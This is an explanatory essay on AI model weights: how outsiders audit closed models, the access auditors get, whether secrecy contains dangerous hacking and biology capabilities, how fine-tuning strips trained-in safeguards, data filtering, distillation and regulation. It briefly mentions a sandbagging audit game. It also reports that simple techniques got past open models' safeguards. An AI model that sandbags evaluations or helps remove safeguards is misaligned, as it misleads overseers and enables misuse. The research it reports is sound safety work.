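Outsiders can check some simpler facts, including whether a provider is running the model it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a company that sells access to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters could save money by running the version with 8 billion, or a model from a different family. Customers would see only the text it produces.

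*One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the services offering Llama models deviated from the published weights. A deviation doesn't prove dishonesty, because providers may round the weights or run different software.

A test of whether a service is running the model it claims to has to allow for randomness, because even the right model gives different answers each time. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) does this by ranking replies. For each prompt, the auditor collects one reply from the service and many from their own copy of the model, then finds where the service's reply ranks among them. If the auditor's copy gives 99 replies, an honest service's reply is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. Over many prompts, the places should spread out evenly, and if they bunch together, the service is running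 something else. In tests, the method could detect a version of Gemma with its weights rounded to four bits. The auditor also needs to use ordinary prompts, because a dishonest provider that recognised a test could send those queries to the real model.

Such a test requires a copy of the model, so it works only if the weights are public. *One Token Is Enough* instead uses the biases that language models show when asked to choose at random, which differ from model to model. If a model asked for a random number up to 100 picks 42 far more often than once in a hundred, that bias helps to identify it, and each sample requires only one token. A customer of a closed model could measure its biases today and again next month. A difference could reveal that the provider had changed something, but not whether the original model was the one it advertised.

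Stronger checks need the provider's help. Finlayson and colleagues' ellipse test can tie log-probabilities to a model if a trusted party holds the ellipse. A provider could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. It would first publish a short code that commits it to one set of weights, then send a proof with each answer that those weights produced it. The customer would learn nothing else about the weights. Finlayson and colleagues say this gives much stronger guarantees than the ellipse but makes running the model "much more expensive". Even a perfect proof would show only which weights produced the answer, and the model could still be unsafe.

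### Between secrecy and release

A developer can let auditors study a model's internals without giving them the weights. Casper and colleagues describe a research interface through which auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's servers but can't copy the weights. Auditors could write and debug their code on a mock model, then submit it to run on the real one. A developer could also let auditors work in a secure room on its premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Contracts and legal duties of confidentiality, like those that bind financial auditors, would discourage leaks.

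These arrangements carry risks. Casper and colleagues warn that an interface can reveal weights indirectly, for instance if it returns the products of weights and activations. Nobody has yet designed an interface that reliably prevents this and is flexible enough for serious research. But they also note that employees may be more likely than auditors to take secrets to a rival, because rivals regularly try to hire them.

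Even slight intermediate access can be useful. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that a model's top scores alone reveal information about its input that isn't in its answer.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches them to phrases in the code.

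| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Phrase in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" processes |

They suggest the lowest level for minor updates and the highest when a model is far more capable than its predecessors or when the release decision depends on the results.

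Evaluators have usually had close to the lowest level of access. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that evaluators often got only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and had days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. For comparison, the team in the sandbagging game spent 160 person-hours, equal to a working week for four people, and also had the model's activations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that developers decide what access to give, and that outsiders' access to internals, source code and training data is "highly limited".

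Charnock and colleagues saw some improvement with more access to written reasoning and longer evaluations. Judging by the experiments, evaluators would probably benefit more in the near future from more time, unfiltered models and permission to fine-tune than from a copy of the weights. That could change if interpretability tools improve.

### Having the weights is not understanding them

Most of the experiments above used planted behaviours, which may leave unusually clear traces in a model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked at behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code and answered that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, instead of 2 to 11.

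An AI investigator looked for causes by editing the prompt and sampling 30 new replies each time. When the function's inputs were named `max` and `min`, the model got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed them `a` and `b`, the model got the range wrong in one of 30. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such cases and used them to test three tools that read activations. They gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some trials it could also use one of the tools. None of the three tools improved its predictions on either of the two open models in the main test. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight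 for better settings.

The tools' output almost always mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but not the connection between them. One tool describes activations in ordinary sentences. Its descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that did change the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that read activations. They left out methods that alter activations, because a predictor that could intervene might run the experiment instead of predicting its result. Those methods need the weights, and they may explain more. But the investigations that found the causes used only queries and cost about one or two dollars each, so an outsider could run the same kind of investigation on a closed model. Even for Gemma 3, whose weights are public, the explanation of its mistake about `randomNum` came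 from renaming two variables in the prompt.

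## Whether secrecy contains dangerous capabilities

If a developer published its weights, auditors would no longer have to ask for access, but neither would anyone who wanted the model's help with a cyberattack. Developers often give this as a reason for keeping weights closed. The argument has four premises:

1. Models can do some things that are too dangerous to make available to everyone.
2. Safeguards against misuse work only while the developer runs the model.
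3. Nobody can take back weights once they are public.
4. Other people can't soon get the same capability in another way.

If only the last premise is false, secrecy can still delay the spread of a capability. The value of that delay depends on how long it lasts and how people use it.

### How dangerous are the capabilities?

The clearest evidence concerns hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI, includes a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The most capable American models completed 28.5 steps on average. The network had no active defenders and had a route deliberately built in for the attacker, so the result shows that these models can break into small, weakly protected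 systems but is much weaker evidence about well-defended ones.

Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, an open model, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but hadn't yet sent them to users.

The public evidence on biological weapons is thinner. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the model could give that help. Researchers often use WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of related but harmless facts. Always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

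### What happens to safeguards after release

Published weights, like stolen ones, run without the provider's filters or monitoring. The only safeguards left are those trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Further training easily removes these safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to build safeguards that would survive such training, and found that several hundred training steps or fewer could consistently undo them. (Each step adjusts the weights slightly using a small batch of examples.) The training data doesn't have to be harmful. Circuit breaking, one of the best existing methods, scrambles a model's activations when it handles dangerous material, but it quickly stopped working when the team trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore weaken the safeguards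 by accident.

A developer who plans to publish weights needs to know how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. OpenAI tested this before it released its GPT-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at risky biology and hacking tasks. Even then, it did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its threshold for high risk. This test was much more useful than checking whether the original model refused requests. But such a test can only use the training methods known at the time, and the weights will still be public when people find better ones.

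Closed weights don't prevent people from misusing a model through its interface, because providers' safeguards are imperfect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected state hackers, criminals, spyware vendors and others used Claude in their operations between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic could ban their accounts once it found them, but a developer can't cut off people who have downloaded its model.

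### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer might try to keep the model from ever learning anything dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

They first searched every document for terms associated with biological threats, such as "pathogen". About 92 per cent of the documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. In the stricter version of the filter, the team discarded all the flagged documents. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed them during the last part of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as the training.

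The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On the biological questions, they scored near chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, a format that makes it harder to succeed by comparing the options. Training on Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still resisted this training substantially, and the team estimates that they withstood more than ten times as much of it as models with earlier safeguards.

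This is the best result so far for making open weights safer, but the attack was fairly small. It took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs and used roughly 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. A well-funded group could do far more. The experiment shows that filtering makes dangerous knowledge harder to restore, but not how much harder for such a group.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the team supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage could simply read it. This is a good reply when the danger lies in a single fact, but it seems less convincing when the reader needs help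 understanding or applying the passage.

The researchers also added false information about biological threats to the training data, expecting it to strengthen the protection. Instead, it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biological questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering training data is probably less suitable for preventing hacking. A developer can leave out documents about dangerous viruses and still have a useful general model, but a model that is good at writing and fixing software already has many of the skills needed to attack it. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.3, announced the model under the title "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

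### How far behind are open models?

Keeping a closed model's weights secret can't contain its capabilities if open models soon match it. Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that performs about as well as the best open one, then comparing their release dates.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AISI, July 2026) tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (US CAISI, 2026) reached similar conclusions. It compares GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on hacking and with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, overall.

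| Measurement | Abilities tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These numbers don't show a clear trend. AISI found that the hacking gap had narrowed since 2025, but Epoch AI's later figure is near the top of AISI's new range, and the two groups use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on an online forum, estimates that public benchmarks understate the general gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because they often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can make the models look worse.

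A gap of a few months can also hide a large difference in ability. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a separate set of 41 real software flaws, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average.

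Open models improved quickly after that. Kimi K3 had scored 32 per cent on those 41 flaws and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. In August, the journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai claimed 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3, compared with 78 per cent for Anthropic's restricted model Mythos 5. Z.ai ran its own test, so its figure isn't strictly comparable with the institutes' results. But an outside company, Irregular, found that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model it had tested. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once.

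Anthropic used secrecy to gain time. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that comparable models "have now arrived" and that the selected organisations had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The delay was useful, but this figure probably overstates how much safer the software became, because a fix protects users only once they install it.

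In hacking, then, others have obtained the same capability after about half a year. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will keep up with the most recent jumps in capability. The estimate also covers only hacking, so the delay could be longer or shorter for biology.

A capability may also become cheaper to use once an open model has it. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either of the Claude models that GLM-5.2 matched.

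### Do distilled models lack safeguards?

Anthropic argues that distillation makes this problem worse because a rival can copy a model's abilities without its protections. One reason to expect this is that many of a closed model's safeguards are filters and monitoring systems around it, which don't appear in the answers the rival's model learns from. The closed model's refusals do appear, but a rival who wants a capable model has little reason to train on them.

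In its September report, Anthropic says its own research found that a model distilled from a leading one could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the leading model's answers contained little about those subjects. Anthropic's explanation is that the student model learns to reason better in general, then applies this to everything else. If so, a provider couldn't prevent this just by blocking questions about weapons. The report doesn't give the results in enough detail for outsiders to judge how large the effect was.

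In October, Anthropic said that distilled models had "in practice" reached the public "without proportionally robust safeguards". Tests of models whose makers are accused of distillation mostly support this, at least for hacking. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting offensive operations. AISI said safeguards hardly impeded its tests of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards switched on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the government tests are more persuasive, although CAISI was milder about GLM-5.2, calling its performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

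None of these tests shows that distillation caused the weakness. An open model trained without distillation would also lack outside filters, and users could remove its refusals. According to Just Security, research suggests that distillation can erode a model's safety training, but separating that effect from the effect of open release would require comparing similar models trained with and without distillation. The developer's choices matter too. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's public release by about two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. It also planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Z.ai can enforce that limit on its own servers but not on downloaded copies.

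Anthropic's account of how Z.ai prepared GLM-5.3 also shows a weakness in relying on any single company to contain a capability. According to the September report, Z.ai first tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful. It then turned to another American company's best model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. If this is right, strong safeguards protected Fable's skills from copying, but Z.ai still obtained similar skills. Preventing that would have required equally strong safeguards at every company with a comparable model.

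### Copying and independent development

Providers can make copying harder by limiting what their interfaces reveal, but this doesn't stop a rival from developing the same capability independently. How well secrecy contains dangerous capabilities therefore depends on whether open models stay so close behind closed ones through copying or through independent development.

Public evidence doesn't settle this. Z.ai said that "scaling post-training is all we did" for GLM-5.3, and that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2. Post-training follows a model's initial training on vast amounts of text, and can use distilled answers, practice by trial and error, or both. Z.ai's statement is therefore compatible with both Anthropic's accusation and largely independent work.

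Z.ai's statement also implies that an assessment of GLM-5.2 on the day of its release would have missed abilities that further training could add two months later. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, and its successor became much better at hacking without a new base model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but not past them. He thinks access to advanced chips sets the real limit. If distillation is essential, open models should start to fall further behind now that Anthropic and OpenAI have made their models harder to distil. Epoch AI's October figure can't be used to test this, because it describes GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August.

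Even if all copying stopped, the delay would end eventually. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If this continues, a capability that needs computing power *C₀* today will need, after *t* months,

$$C(t)=C_0\cdot 2^{-t/8}$$

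At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million in computing power today would cost $12.5 million in two years, even if chips didn't get cheaper. Many more organisations could then afford it, and containing the capability would depend on all of them keeping their weights closed. The past rate may not continue, but progress would have to slow a lot before secrecy could contain a capability for decades.

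The models also become easier to run. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from at most a year earlier.

### The case for open weights

Open weights have benefits that a closed service can't easily match, and AISI lists several. Users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to a particular task, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. Researchers can study the weights directly, as AISI's own transparency team does for some of its work.

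Anthropic's September report contains a good example of the privacy benefit, although the company doesn't present it that way. According to the report, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days. The customers thought Moonshot's Kimi model was answering, and some had included internal code and working passwords. A customer who ran Kimi on their own computers would not have had this problem.

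Openness can also help people defend against attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

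The Firefox result supports Papadatos on this point, because an attacker could exploit a flaw after its fix is published but before users install it. But attackers may not always gain more. Fasano and colleagues, who criticise GLM-5.3's safeguards, accept that its abilities can also help defenders. Who benefits more probably depends on how quickly defenders can act. For software, they may need only days or weeks to install a fix. Amodei is more worried about biology, where someone might create a virus quickly but developing and distributing a vaccine could take years.

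Restricted access can partly meet defenders' needs, as the limited release of Mythos Preview showed, but a private company then decides who counts as a defender. It may exclude a small hospital or a foreign government. The company can also raise its prices or close an account. O'Brien and colleagues, whose research tries to reduce the risks of open models, list the "deconcentration of power" among the benefits of openness. Amodei agrees that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses, and give customers more control. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

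Closed weights don't guarantee that whoever controls a model will use it safely. Amodei says his greatest concern is an authoritarian government having a more powerful model than anyone else, and that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army. Secrecy would then make it harder for everyone else to find out what the model could do.

The case for openness is strongest for models that add little to what anyone can already download, and much weaker for the first model with a new and dangerous ability. A developer can keep such a model closed and still publish it later, but publishing it can't be undone.

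### What the law requires

Current rules focus more on protecting closed weights than on who may publish them. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to protect those models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already available to download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. If open models stay about half a year behind closed ones, a leading closed model could qualify for the exemption about half a year after its release.

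California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they secure their unreleased weights. Neither SB 53 nor the European law bans open release as such, but the European law's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies to open models too.

The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the framework didn't yet cover open models. The gap is odd if the aim is to prevent misuse, because a developer can add safeguards to a closed model after a bad test result, but an open model needs testing before its weights are public.

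In July, after reports that American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models, Amodei argued that such a ban would protect AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. He proposed mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. An American law of this kind might not bind Z.ai or Moonshot, whose open models came closest to the leading closed ones in the 2026 hacking tests. Amodei says testing would have to be global, and thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, since preventing them is in its interest too.
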